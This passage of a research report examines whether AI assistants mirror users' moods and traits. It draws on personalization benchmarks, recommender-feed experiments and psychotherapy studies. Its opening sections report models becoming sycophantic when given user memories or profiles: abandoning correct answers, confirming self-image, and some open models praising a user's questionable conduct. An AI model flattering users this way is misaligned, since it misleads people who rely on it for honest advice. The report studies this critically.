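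Filtering by topic would help remove many irrelevant notes, such as a note that someone is vegetarian when the question is about bicycle tyres. Traits may be harder to filter out because they don't have a topic, so a note like "worries easily" could seem relevant to almost any question.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that called for an objective answer, with memories of the user's beliefs and self-image listed in the prompt. The median model was sycophantic on 97.8 per cent of the questions. This figure is a poor estimate of how often sycophancy happens in ordinary use, because the team used an automated search to find combinations of memories and questions that caused failures, and counted a question as failed if even one of three replies was sycophantic. The more useful result is that models failed most often when a question invited them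 to confirm the user's self-image.

In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with a user profile, retrieved conversations, both or neither, to separate the effects of the two. Personalization worsened results on their measure of sycophancy by an average of 61.7 per cent.

The figures from the four benchmarks aren't comparable. MIST counts correct answers that a model abandons, PersistBench counts failures on questions selected for difficulty, and the other two report relative changes in a score. But all four show that remembered information about a user can make replies more sycophantic. GPT-5.1 did not change significantly in Jain and colleagues' test, but its successor GPT-5.2 changed a great deal in MIST, so a model that resists one form of personalization may not resist another.

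Changes in a model's replies also don't always produce matching changes in people. In Akbulut and colleagues' five-day trial, how close people felt to the model and how competent they thought it was depended more on repeated use than on personalization. Personalization did affect how people sought advice and shared information about themselves.

### Which trait changes the reply?

None of these results shows whether anxious users get more anxious replies than calm users do. Kelley and Riedl averaged over random combinations of traits so they could attribute any change to personalization itself. If models became gentler with worriers and harsher with irritable people, the two effects could cancel out in the average.

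An additional test suggests that personality may matter little, and that almost any information about the user may be enough to make a model more open. In this test, a sentence or two giving only the user's age, gender, education, employment and social class replaced the full description. When the user disagreed with it, Qwen3 235B was more open in 83.5 per cent of comparisons using the short descriptions and 84.5 per cent using the full ones. A neutral passage about Washington, DC, had no effect.

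Another test suggests that the type of person does matter. A separate model rated how much each invented user would want validation rather than directness, and users who seemed to want validation received more open replies. Kelley and Riedl don't say which traits gave that impression. They drew the traits independently, so they could find out without a new experiment, for example by comparing replies to users high and low in neuroticism.

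Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a larger difference for openness to disagreement, which is narrower than openness in the Big Five and could be a passing state rather than a trait. Models given no user profile agreed inappropriately with 34 per cent of messages from users who signalled little of this openness, but with only 14 per cent from those who signalled a lot.

Wang and colleagues also measure which user attributes, including age, economic status, health and emotional state, lead a model to leave out advice that would have been useful to the user. This can show that a model treats people differently, but not that it mirrors them.

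*The Company You Keep* (Henestrosa, Lu and colleagues, 2026) varied one "Dark Triad" personality trait at a time: Machiavellianism (strategic manipulation), narcissism (self-importance) or psychopathy (callousness and recklessness). In each of the 192 messages written for the study, a user describes something they did and asks for approval. Four models corrected the user in 90 per cent of replies and encouraged them in 4 per cent.

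Most of the encouragement came from the two open models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3-Next, in response to the mildest messages. Qwen corrected the user in every one of the most serious cases but encouraged them in 23 per cent of the mild ones. In one mild case, a user told their parents about a brother's risky investments and a sister's overspending, and thought it natural that the parents trusted the user more as a result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 questioned the user's motives and GPT-5 suggested fairer ways to talk about the siblings, while the two open models praised the user's maturity.

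The results are reassuring about blatant cases, but mild ones are probably more common. Because every message describes questionable conduct, the study also can't separate the trait from the behaviour or show how the models would treat a narcissist who asks for a recipe.

In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by starting with an ordinary simulated user and adding one characteristic at a time. They tested 13 characteristics, including each of the Big Five traits, and compared the resulting conversations on the same topics. They also checked that adding a neutral description of similar length had almost no effect on how simulated users talked to the assistant.

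The study measured how often users and assistants attribute thoughts and feelings to each other. Of all the user characteristics, neuroticism most increased how often the assistant commented on the user's state of mind, by 7.7 percentage points. The assistant had no description of the user's personality, so it must have been responding to what the neurotic users wrote.

It doesn't show mirroring, however, because an assistant can comment on a user's worry without sounding worried. Researchers could test for mirroring with the same design by scoring how worried the assistant sounds. They would eventually need real people, because simulated users vary so much. In Yan and colleagues' study, simulated users treated the assistant as having a mind more often when they were given an anxious need for closeness, but the increase ranged from 2 to 24 percentage points depending on which model played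 the user.

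## What do recommender systems show about feeding people's tendencies back to them?

Most studies of chatbots last minutes or weeks, which is too short to show what years of adaptation do to a person. Recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts, videos or products each person sees, have a longer history. Instagram, TikTok and X adapt their feeds to how each user behaves, and researchers have run experiments on several such feeds.

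Most of these systems rely on engagement ranking, which orders content by how likely a user is to click, reply, share or keep watching. Typically, a model predicts the probability of each action, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, an unofficial guide to X's published code, lists a weight of 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply. With those weights, a post with a 10 per cent chance of a like scores 0.05. A post with no chance of a like but a 0.4 per cent chance of a reply scores 0.054 and ranks higher in the feed, even if the likely reply is an insult.

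### Enjoyment and compulsion

Cristiana Firullo, a doctoral researcher at Cornell, became interested in this problem when she had an eating disorder. In *Addressing the "Cursed Equilibrium" of Social Media Algorithms* (Rand and Hendrix, 2025), she says she would open Instagram for entertainment and get endless videos about exercise and healthy recipes.

Firullo argues that obsession produces a stronger signal than enjoyment. Someone with an eating disorder watches diet videos more reliably than someone who just likes cooking, so the system shows them more of those videos. The extra videos feed the obsession, which makes the signal stronger. Firullo calls this a "cursed equilibrium". She doesn't think companies intend it, because happy users are more likely to come back, but companies can't measure happiness, so they use engagement instead. Removing bad posts doesn't solve the problem, because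 a smoothie recipe breaks no rules and the harm comes from seeing fifty of them in a row.

This is a hypothesis, based partly on her own experience. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) formalizes the central idea. In its model, every item has some *enrichment*, which is the value a user gets from it, and some *temptation*, which affects what the user chooses without adding value. Both vary from person to person. Suppose, for simplicity, that people choose whatever has the highest total. A documentary with an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 1 then ties with a gossip video that scores 2 and 7. A system that uses only data on people's choices can't distinguish the two, however much data it collects. It needs other evidence, such as what people say the next day about what they watched.

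*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) simulates a recommender that picks one of 1,000 videos each day, with the goal of getting the user to watch it to the end. Each video has five features that appeal to the user's preferences, such as genre and storyline, and five that exploit irrationalities, such as a weakness for cliffhangers. A recommender given only the user's irrationalities does as well as one given only the preferences. This is because the simulation treats both kinds of feature identically, so the result doesn't show how well exploitation works on real people. But nothing in the recommender's goal favors satisfying users over exploiting them.

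Some kinds of engagement data may be better than others. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) argues that X's scoring lets instant reactions and more reflective engagement substitute for each other. It proposes a score in which instant reactions count only when reflective engagement accompanies them. That might help with posts people share before reading, but less with Firullo's diet videos, since people can also think carefully about an obsession.

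### Hostile posts on Twitter, X and Bluesky

Ranking by engagement can do harm because people often engage with political content they don't want to see. As Stray, Baker and colleagues note in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Milli and colleagues found that Twitter users felt angry or sad when they viewed the political tweets that the site recommended. In February 2023, 62 per cent of the political tweets at the top of Twitter's ranked feed expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent at the top of a chronological feed. Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but they preferred the political tweets in the chronological feed. Their revealed preferences, which the ranking infers from behaviour, differed from their stated preferences.

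Stated preferences have problems too. Sorting the same tweets by what people said they wanted made the feed less angry, but mainly by removing hostility towards the reader's own side, while hostility towards the other side remained.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the same gap on X in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They asked 715 American users about 19 values, such as tolerance and hedonism, and collected posts from their feeds in September and October 2024. Posts from the accounts people followed tended to reflect their values, but the posts that the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to conflict with them.

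According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein traced the mismatch to replies, which made up only 6.8 per cent of interactions but seemed to have a large influence on the ranking. People replied to posts that annoyed them, and X showed them more posts like these. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* is therefore too broad when it says that people engage more with content they disagree with.

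The study was observational, so it can't establish that this loop caused the mismatch. X may promote some kinds of content to everyone. In an article for Stuff, the researchers write that X was most likely to amplify posts about upholding tradition, following rules or keeping society safe. That would create a mismatch for many liberal users even if X ignored their replies, and the mismatch was worse for Democrats. But Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed that angry replies had been bringing people more of the same content. He wrote on X that the company had since given replies to friends' posts 15 times as much weight, and that this cut "ragebait" by an order of magnitude.

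Bluesky, a smaller social network, lets outsiders build feeds, so researchers can run experiments there knowing how the ranking works. William Brady and colleagues randomly gave 2,000 American users one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one showed the newest first, and one reduced the influence of extreme and very frequent posters. Compared with the newest-first feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37 per cent before the election and nearly 80 per cent after it, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*.

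The people reading these feeds didn't become noticeably more hostile in what they posted, liked or shared. According to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), hardly anyone in the study engaged with toxic posts. A small number of very active users supplied most of the engagement, and the ranking then showed everyone else the posts those users had engaged with. This process differs from Firullo's because the typical user was seeing other people's tendencies rather than their own.

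Brady's team measured what people saw and did, but people don't always post when they're angry. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, asked people how they felt while scrolling. A browser extension changed the order of posts on X for 1,256 Americans in the summer of 2024. After three normal days, some people spent a week seeing far fewer posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, while others saw about 11 more of them a day. Each group had its own control group with an unchanged feed.

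People rated their anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale when they saw fewer hostile posts, and about 5 points higher when they saw more. Sadness moved in the same direction by about 4 points, while calm and excitement didn't change significantly. At the end of the week, people who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-degree scale, and people who had seen more felt 2.5 degrees colder.

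This is good evidence that hostile posts make people angrier. It is weaker evidence that people's own clicks are to blame, because hostile political posts didn't attract more engagement than moderate political ones. The early version of the study also found no significant change in how much people used X. But The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that in the version published in *Science*, people shown fewer hostile posts spent slightly less time on the site and gave fewer likes.

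### Teenagers who dislike their bodies, and accounts that seem depressed

A feed that follows the attention of someone who is depressed or has an eating disorder comes closer to mirroring a trait or state than a feed that follows someone's anger at politicians, because that anger is partly about the politicians.

In October 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta study of 1,149 teenagers who used Instagram. "Eating disorder adjacent" content made up 10.5 per cent of the posts seen by teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, compared with 3.3 per cent for the others. Meta's researchers did not claim that the posts caused the dissatisfaction. Unhappy teenagers may look for such posts, Instagram may show them more of these posts because they linger on them, or the posts may make them unhappy. All three could be true at once, which would be a feedback loop, but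 a single comparison isn't enough to distinguish a loop from any one of these explanations.

In *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026) isolated TikTok's part in the process with simulated users. They ran 30 new accounts for a week in January 2026. On the first day, half the accounts searched for phrases like "I feel depressed and lonely", and half for phrases like "depression help". A model then decided how long each account watched each video. Some accounts watched videos about mental health for an extra 25 seconds, some skipped them, and some watched everything for about the same time.

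What an account watched affected its feed far more than what it searched for. Mental health videos grew to about 45 per cent of the feed for accounts that lingered on them, whichever phrases they had searched for, compared with 16 to 20 per cent for accounts that watched everything equally and 11 to 13 per cent for accounts that skipped them. Every account began with a search, so the audit doesn't show how many such videos a new user would get without one.

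A feed full of mental health videos isn't necessarily bad for someone who wants help. Accounts that had searched for help and kept watching got more supportive videos than potentially harmful ones, while accounts that had searched for expressions of distress got more potentially harmful ones, though both groups got some of each. Most of the potentially harmful videos involved self-diagnosis or "toxic positivity", the insistence on being cheerful whatever happens, but some concerned suicide or self-harm. The automated labels agreed only moderately with a human's, so the overall difference in volume is more reliable than the exact mix.

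The audit found that TikTok recommends more of whatever a user lingers on. Because the audit used simulated users, it can't show whether depressed people linger on sad videos or whether those videos worsen their depression.

### Experiments that found little or no effect

The best-known evidence against harmful feedback loops comes from experiments that academics ran with Meta during the 2020 American election and published in 2023. The researchers put some users' Facebook and Instagram feeds in chronological order, removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources. As Stray and colleagues summarize, none of these changes measurably affected polarization.

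One objection is that Facebook's usual ranking wasn't running for the whole period. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* points out that the company made temporary emergency changes after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. These changes reduced misinformation in the comparison feed.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that switching an algorithm off may not undo its effects. In 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to either its ranked feed or a feed in time order for about seven weeks. People who switched from time order to the ranked feed became more conservative in their policy views, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined measure. People who switched the other way didn't become less conservative. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists,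 and they kept following them after leaving it.

Yet neither switch affected how people felt about the opposing party, which is evidence against the idea that ranked feeds make everyone more hostile. The shift in policy views was also mostly towards what X promoted, whereas a feed that mirrored its users would have moved conservatives to the right and liberals to the left. One possible sign of reinforcement was that the ranked feed made people more likely to reject the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, a change that seems to have been concentrated among his more loyal supporters.

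Stray and colleagues tested whether better rankings could help. Over six months around the 2024 election, they used a browser extension to show 9,386 people either their normal feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X or one of five alternatives, such as feeds with more constructive posts or more news from reliable sources. Taken together, the alternatives reduced polarization by about 0.03 standard deviations. They had no detectable effect on well-being, and people rated their experience on the platforms slightly worse. The extension worked only on desktop computers, which probably weakened the effect, but an effect several times larger would still be small.

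In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) argue that average exposure to false and inflammatory content is low, and that most of it occurs in a small group of people who actively look for it. They reject the common belief that algorithms are largely responsible for this exposure.

The small average effect is reassuring for ordinary users, but less so for the vulnerable people this report is concerned with, who seek out more of what harms them. A small average could mean that nobody is much affected, or that a few people are affected a great deal. Most of these experiments studied politics in the general population, so they provide little evidence about how a feed affects someone with an eating disorder.

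### A feedback loop with numbers

Whether a loop like Firullo's runs away or fades out depends on how strong each step is. A simple model of a conversation makes this clearer. Let *d* be how far a user's state, such as anger, is above its usual level. After each turn:

next *d* = (*a* + *c* × *m*) × *d*

Here *a* is carry-over, the share of the feeling that would remain regardless of the reply. *m* is the degree of matching, from 0 for a reply with no anger to 1 for a reply as angry as the user. *c* is the user's sensitivity to the reply.

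Suppose *a* is 0.7 and *c* is 0.4. Full matching multiplies the anger by 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 each turn, half matching by 0.9 and no matching by 0.7. After ten turns, the anger is about 2.6 times its starting level with full matching, 0.35 times with half matching and 0.03 times with none. These results are in the first row of the table, and the other rows are based on different assumptions.

| Carry-over (*a*) | Sensitivity (*c*) | Anger after ten turns, full matching | Half matching | No matching |
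|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

Anger grows only if *a* + *c* × *m* is more than 1. In the first row, that happens when *m* is above 0.75, so a small increase in matching can make fading anger grow instead. The user in the second row is less sensitive, and even full matching does little harm. The user in the third row is no more sensitive than the second, but their moods last longer, and full matching stops the anger from fading at all. Two people could therefore get identical replies and react equally to each one, yet end up in very different states.

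The model is an illustration, and nobody has fitted these numbers to data. Real anger has a limit, and people get interrupted or go to bed. The model also makes complementing look too easy. If a calm reply counts as a negative *m*, the formula implies that the more strongly an assistant opposes the user's mood, the faster the mood fades. This is doubtful, because telling a furious person to calm down often doesn't work.

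### Do people move towards the machine?

If *c* were zero, an assistant's matching would have no effect on the user's state. Piccardi and colleagues' results suggest that *c* is above zero for hostile posts, since seeing more of them made people angrier. They also suggest that carry-over is low from one day to the next, because the differences in emotion had disappeared by the final survey. That survey may have been less sensitive than the questions in the feed, though, because it asked people to recall how often they had felt each emotion over the past week. Carry-over could also be much higher between messages sent a minute apart.

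Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested how a bias passes from people to an AI and back. People glanced at a set of 12 faces and judged whether they looked more happy or more sad on average. They chose "sad" slightly too often, about 53 per cent of the time. A neural network trained on their answers exaggerated this bias and chose "sad" about 65 per cent of the time. When new participants saw the network's answers, they became more likely to choose "sad". Seeing other people's answers influenced them less, and participants underestimated how much the AI had affected them.

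An AI that picks up a small human bias can return a larger one, and people then absorb some of it. But the participants in the experiment were judging strangers' faces, not their own lives. The network had also learned from a group's answers, so it wasn't mirroring any individual participant. Of the four layers, the experiment is about judgement, and it doesn't show that people became sadder.

Li, Song and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to temperament in *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*. They had 92 people rate themselves on 20 traits, chat with GPT-4o for about nine minutes and then rate themselves again. Half discussed personal topics, such as what they would do if time and money were no object, and the rest discussed impersonal ones, such as why cats are popular online. The researchers left GPT-4o's personality at its default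 and measured it by having the model answer the same questionnaire 100 times.

After personal conversations, people described themselves as more like the chatbot. The average gap between their rating of a trait and the chatbot's fell from about 21 points to 19 on a 100-point scale. The gap didn't change significantly after impersonal conversations. People who chatted longer shifted more, but they chose when to stop, so the length may not have been the cause. Of the people who discussed personal topics, 72 per cent said they hadn't noticed any change in how they saw themselves.

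A two-point shift on a questionnaire taken straight after a chat is small, and Li and colleagues describe it as short-term. The questionnaire also measures how people describe themselves, which can change even if their behaviour doesn't. Still, the shift suggests that *c* is above zero for something closer to personality than a judgement about faces is.

People who had personal conversations with the chatbot became more similar to each other because they all moved towards its personality. The chatbot didn't mirror anyone, so the result is as much a reason to avoid a fixed personality as to avoid matching. If hundreds of millions of people confide in an assistant with one cheerful default, it may draw them all slightly towards its developer's idea of a good personality. An assistant that matched a quiet person's quietness would at least avoid that.

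Neither experiment tested an assistant that follows a particular user's mood while that user's mood follows the assistant's. The evidence makes a positive *c* likely, but it doesn't show that *c* is large enough for anyone's anxiety or anger to grow.

### From feeds to conversation

Reading behaviour as approval is almost the same problem for assistants as it is for recommender systems. A user who keeps asking about calories might be enjoying a new diet or be unable to stop, and a developer who counts messages can't tell which. Training on users' approval has a similar weakness, since people can approve of what harms them. Firullo's point about accumulation also applies to assistants. An assistant might give a sensible answer about low-calorie lunches on Monday and another about skipping breakfast on Tuesday. By the end of the month, the user has had a hundred such answers, none of which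 would look wrong to someone checking them one at a time.

Memory may add to this by making a temporary state look like a trait. A few days of lingering on mental health videos was enough to fill almost half of a TikTok feed with them. A memory profile containing "interested in depression" after one bad week could have a similar effect on an assistant's replies for months.

The evidence on anger transfers less well to assistants. X seems to have provoked people with posts they disagreed with, whereas a mirroring assistant would take their side. Both can leave someone angry, but for different reasons, and the feed experiments tested something closer to being insulted by a stranger than to having a friend agree that something is outrageous.

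Feeds can also change people's idea of what is normal. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* describes four preregistered studies with 7,295 people and simulated feeds. Engagement ranking filled the feeds with moral and emotional political posts, which led people to overestimate how common such posts were. This helped explain why they intended to post more of them. Brady's team found no such increase in what people actually posted on Bluesky. An assistant is only one voice, so it can't easily give the impression that everyone is furious.

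But an assistant talks about the user's own life. It may tell them what to do about their marriage, which a post about a senator doesn't do, and they can act on the advice within the hour. Users could therefore be more sensitive to an assistant's replies than to posts, though nobody has compared the two directly.

An assistant also has much better information than a feed. TikTok responded mainly to how long an account spent on a video, and much less to whether the account had searched for sympathy or for help. People often tell an assistant what they want and why. When they don't, it can ask whether they want another recipe or would like to stop thinking about food for the evening.

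## When do psychotherapists match a client's temperament, and when do they not?

For decades, psychotherapy researchers have studied how a therapist's way of talking affects whether clients get better, whereas the companies behind feeds mostly measure how long people stay. Therapists also see hostile, anxious and impulsive people every week, so they have had to work out which parts of a client's temperament to match.

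### The interpersonal circle

In the 1950s, Timothy Leary and other psychologists began describing how people treat each other on two scales, one running from hostile to friendly and the other from submissive to dominant. These scales are the axes of the interpersonal circle, on which any remark can be placed. Robert Carson and Donald Kiesler later developed the rule that people tend to answer friendliness with friendliness and hostility with hostility, but dominance with submission and submission with dominance. For example, according to *Interpersonal Problems and Their Impact on Alliance Ruptures in Psychotherapy*, dominant, hostile behaviour tends to draw a submissive, hostile reply.

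| First remark | Example | Reply the rule predicts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly, dominant | "Let's fix this. I'll start." | Friendly, submissive | "Great, I'll follow you." |
| Friendly, submissive | "I'm lost. Can you help?" | Friendly, dominant | "Of course. Open the first file." |
| Hostile, dominant | "You've got this wrong again." | Hostile, submissive | "Fine. Have it your way." |
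| Hostile, submissive | "You obviously know best." | Hostile, dominant | "I do, so try listening." |

Psychologists call it "complementary" to answer hostility with hostility and to answer dominance with submission, although the first mirrors the other person's behavior and the second is its opposite.

The last two rows show why a hostile client is hard to help. A client who sulks makes a therapist want to lecture, and the lecture gives the client another reason to sulk. Both responses come naturally, and the cycle can continue for months. Therapists therefore train to withhold their natural response. Nissen-Lie, Havik and colleagues (2013) cite research on the ability to resist "counteraggression" when a patient belittles or rejects the therapist.

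When a client talks openly about a private feeling, therapists constantly respond in the complementary way, by listening warmly. *Therapeutic Atmosphere in Psychotherapy Sessions* links friendly exchanges like these to good outcomes, but every patient in that study did well, so it had no poor outcomes for comparison. *The Effects of Psychotherapist's and Clients' Interpersonal Behaviors* notes that complementary pairs generally tend to be more satisfied with their relationships, but that few studies have tested this between helpers and the people they help.

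The right amount of complementarity may also change during therapy. Dietzel's doctoral dissertation found no difference in complementarity between successful and unsuccessful therapies early on, but the successful ones had less of it in the middle stage, when most of the work happens. This would make sense if therapists need to get along with a client first and later stop responding to the client's habits the way people usually do.

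### Hostility in the third session

In 1986, William Henry, Thomas Schacht and Hans Strupp used recordings from an earlier Vanderbilt University study to test whether hostile exchanges were more common in failed therapy. According to Macdonald, Cartwright and Brown's *A quantitative and qualitative exploration of client-therapist interaction and engagement in treatment*, the team picked two patients for each of four therapists, one who had improved a lot and one who had improved little. Coders then placed each remark from 15 to 20 minutes of each patient's third session on a more detailed version of the circle.

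The same therapists were more hostile and controlling with patients who improved little. In those pairs, therapist and patient also responded to each other's hostility with hostility more often. Much of the hostility was indirect. The unsuccessful sessions contained more remarks that carried two messages at once, such as "I'm glad you finally did the exercise".

Henry, Schacht and Strupp (1990) repeated the study with 14 therapist-patient pairs in *Patient and Therapist Introject, Interpersonal Process, and Differential Psychotherapy Outcome*, judging success by whether patients had started to treat themselves better. The more often a therapist made subtly hostile and controlling remarks, the more often the patient made self-blaming ones. Therapists who were harsh towards themselves also tended to behave worse towards patients. Henry and his colleagues think patients learn to treat themselves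 as the therapist treats them, so that even a little hostility can prevent improvement.

Neither study could show that the hostility caused the failures. Comparing two patients of the same therapist rules out the possibility that the patients who did badly had worse therapists. But some patients may be both harder to like and harder to help, so the difficulty of the case could explain both the therapist's irritation and the poor outcome.

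Some of the hostility seems to come from a therapist persisting with a technique. Schut, Castonguay and colleagues (2005), in *Therapist Interpretation, Patient–Therapist Interpersonal Process, and Outcome in Psychodynamic Psychotherapy*, studied 14 patients with avoidant personality disorder, which involves extreme fear of rejection. Therapists who more often interpreted the meaning of a patient's behaviour had more hostile exchanges with their patients. Even a little hostility around these interpretations was associated with worse outcomes.

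Schut and colleagues also describe what Piper and colleagues heard in recordings of patients who later dropped out. A patient would complain that the therapist kept returning to painful feelings. The therapist would interpret the complaint, the patient would disagree or go silent, and the therapist would interpret that too, until they were arguing and the therapist became sarcastic or condescending. The patient would agree to come back the next week but never return. An assistant that kept reframing a user's complaint after the user rejected the first reframing could start a similar argument, even if it stayed polite.

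Several later studies agreed with Henry's team, but one that Henry co-wrote did not. Critchfield, Henry and colleagues (2007), in *Interpersonal Process and Outcome in Variants of Cognitive–Behavioral Psychotherapy*, coded sessions from 24 people treated for constant, excessive worry. Eight were still well a year after treatment, eight had never recovered, and eight had recovered and then relapsed. Hostility did not differ significantly between those who stayed well and either other group.

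There was very little hostility to study. Hostile remarks averaged 4 to 8 per cent of what therapists said in the groups here, compared with 13 to 16 per cent in unsuccessful cases in the earlier research. Critchfield and colleagues think the detailed treatment manuals and weekly supervision may have kept the therapists even-tempered. Five pairs had high levels of hostility, and the clients in all five were among the 16 people who relapsed or never recovered. However, even if hostility had nothing to do with outcome, this would happen by chance about one time in ten.

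Macdonald and colleagues also got mixed results when they compared six first interviews at an alcohol service. However, in the service's earlier research with 131 clients, the share who engaged in treatment ranged from 18 to 76 per cent depending on which therapist interviewed them. Clients were less likely to engage if they felt criticized or if the therapist seemed to be playing a part. A therapist who hides irritation behind professional calm may therefore lose clients too.

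### Fitting the therapy to the person

A client who argues may be acting out of *reactance*, the urge to resist when someone seems to be limiting one's freedom, rather than hostility. Some people feel this urge much more readily than others. *Resistance/Reactance Level* (Beutler, Harwood and colleagues, 2011) combined 12 studies with 1,102 patients and found that these people did better when the therapist gave fewer instructions, while compliant patients did better with more direction. The average effect size was 0.82, meaning that patients with a well-fitting therapy did roughly 0.82 standard deviations better than those with a badly fitting one. A 2018 update, *Adapting psychotherapy to patient reactance level*, found almost the same effect, 0.79, across 13 studies.

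These effects are very large for psychotherapy, and there are reasons to think they are overestimates. Effects in the 12 studies ranged from 0.14 to 1.40. Larry Beutler, who proposed the idea, co-wrote five of the studies. Another four were analyses of a single alcohol-treatment project, Project MATCH. Those four supplied more than half of the patients, some of whom may be counted more than once, and three of the four studies had effects above 1.1. The other eight studies, weighted by size, average about 0.64.

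Beutler's group found a similar pattern for coping style. Some people *externalize*, dealing with distress by acting on impulse or blaming their circumstances. Others *internalize*, turning inward and often blaming themselves. In *Coping Style*, Beutler, Harwood and colleagues (2011) found that externalizers did better in therapies that worked directly on symptoms, for example by teaching skills, while internalizers did better in therapies that aimed at insight. The effect size was 0.55 across 12 studies. In *Fitting psychotherapy to patient coping style*, Beutler, Kimpara and colleagues (2018) found a slightly larger effect of 0.60 across 18 studies.

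In several of these cases, the treatment that fits a trait supplies what people with that trait lack. Impulsive people practice self-control, and anxious people in exposure treatment face what they avoid. But there are exceptions, since in insight therapy people who already look inward learn to look further inward, and resistant people get the freedom they were demanding.

The idea of treating people with the opposite of their habits has had one direct test. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial for Identifying the Most Suitable Treatment for Depression*, Zilcha-Mano, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 100 people with depression to one of two 16-session therapies. One offered only support, such as empathy and affirmation. The other also confronted patients with the patterns in their relationships. The researchers predicted in advance that people with high attachment anxiety, who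 fear losing others and seek closeness too insistently, would gain more from the second therapy.

Supportive therapy and therapy that combined support with challenge worked equally well on average, but people who crave reassurance did better with the combination. People who avoid closeness were predicted to gain more from support alone, but they did not. Earlier studies of attachment had also disagreed, so this is moderate evidence for one trait and no evidence for a general rule that therapy should run opposite to a client's temperament. Research on pairing patients with therapists of similar or opposite personality is also inconsistent, according to *Matching Patient and Therapist Anaclitic–Introjective Personality Configurations Matters for Psychotherapy Outcomes*.

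Therapists can also ask clients how much direction, emotional intensity and challenge they want. *Recognition and Resistance in Early Psychotherapeutic Encounters* reports that clients who get what they prefer are more satisfied, more likely to finish therapy and modestly better off. These benefits may depend on the setting, since a match between preferences and type of therapy did not predict better results among 470 clients of trainee therapists.

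A broader review suggests that the benefits of fitting therapy to the client are much smaller. *Efficacy of personalized psychological interventions* (Nye, Delgadillo and Barkham, 2023) reviewed randomized trials in which therapists set out to personalize treatment from the start. In the nine trials with enough data, personalized therapy beat standard therapy by 0.22 standard deviations, or by 0.14 when trials at high risk of bias were excluded.

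That doesn't directly contradict Beutler's figures, because most of the trials that Nye and colleagues reviewed tailored treatment to symptoms, other diagnoses or severity rather than to personality. They also compared a good fit with ordinary treatment, which suits many people by chance, whereas Beutler compared a good fit with a bad one. But a developer deciding whether to adapt an assistant to each user is also choosing between tailored and ordinary treatment, so 0.14 is probably the better estimate of how much adapting would help.

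### Valid feelings and mistaken conclusions

In dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT), therapists try to accept clients as they are while helping them change. The psychologist Marsha Linehan developed it for people at high risk of suicide, many of whom had borderline personality disorder, which involves intense emotions and unstable relationships. Linehan first tried ordinary behaviour therapy, but clients took the constant push to change as criticism. Acceptance alone also failed, because it left them with the problems that made them want to die.

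DBT therapists *validate* a client by saying what makes sense about the client's reaction and why. Linehan distinguished several ways a reaction can make sense. It may be understandable given the person's history, justified by what is happening now, or useful for getting what the person wants. A reaction can make sense in one of these ways but not the others, and the therapist should validate only what makes sense about it.

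Suppose a friend hasn't answered a client's message for two days, and the client says, "She's finished with me. I'm going to tell her I never liked her anyway." A DBT therapist might reply, "Your father used to stop speaking to you for days when he was angry, so of course two days of silence hurts. We don't know why she hasn't answered. If you send that, you could lose a friend you want to keep. What would get you through tonight without sending it?"

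The client's hurt is valid given their childhood, but their conclusion that the friendship is over isn't, because the only evidence is an unanswered message. The planned reply would also work against what the client wants. In terms of the four layers, the therapist acknowledges the emotion, doesn't adopt the judgement and argues against the action.

Telling the client that the friend is probably just busy would also be a guess, and it would imply that the client had no reason to be upset. Validation doesn't require knowing what the friend is thinking, so it suits an assistant, which usually has only the user's account.

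DBT has good evidence behind it. In a trial that Linehan and colleagues published in 2006, women who received DBT were half as likely to attempt suicide as those who saw other expert therapists. But DBT also includes skills classes and telephone coaching, so its success doesn't show how much the validation contributed.

A small trial from 2002 comes closer to separating the effects of validation from those of DBT's methods for change. Linehan and colleagues gave 23 women with heroin dependence and borderline personality disorder either DBT or a therapy that combined validation with a 12-step programme but left out those methods. All 12 women in the validation group stayed for the full year, compared with 7 of 11 in the DBT group. Both groups used less heroin at first. In the last four months of treatment, use rose again in the validation group but not in the DBT group, although the two were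 similar at a follow-up four months later. With so few people this is only a hint, but it fits the idea that validation keeps people in therapy and something else has to help them change.

### What an assistant doesn't have

A therapist usually starts with a diagnosis, the client's consent, an agreed goal and some idea of when treatment will end, while an assistant usually has none of these.

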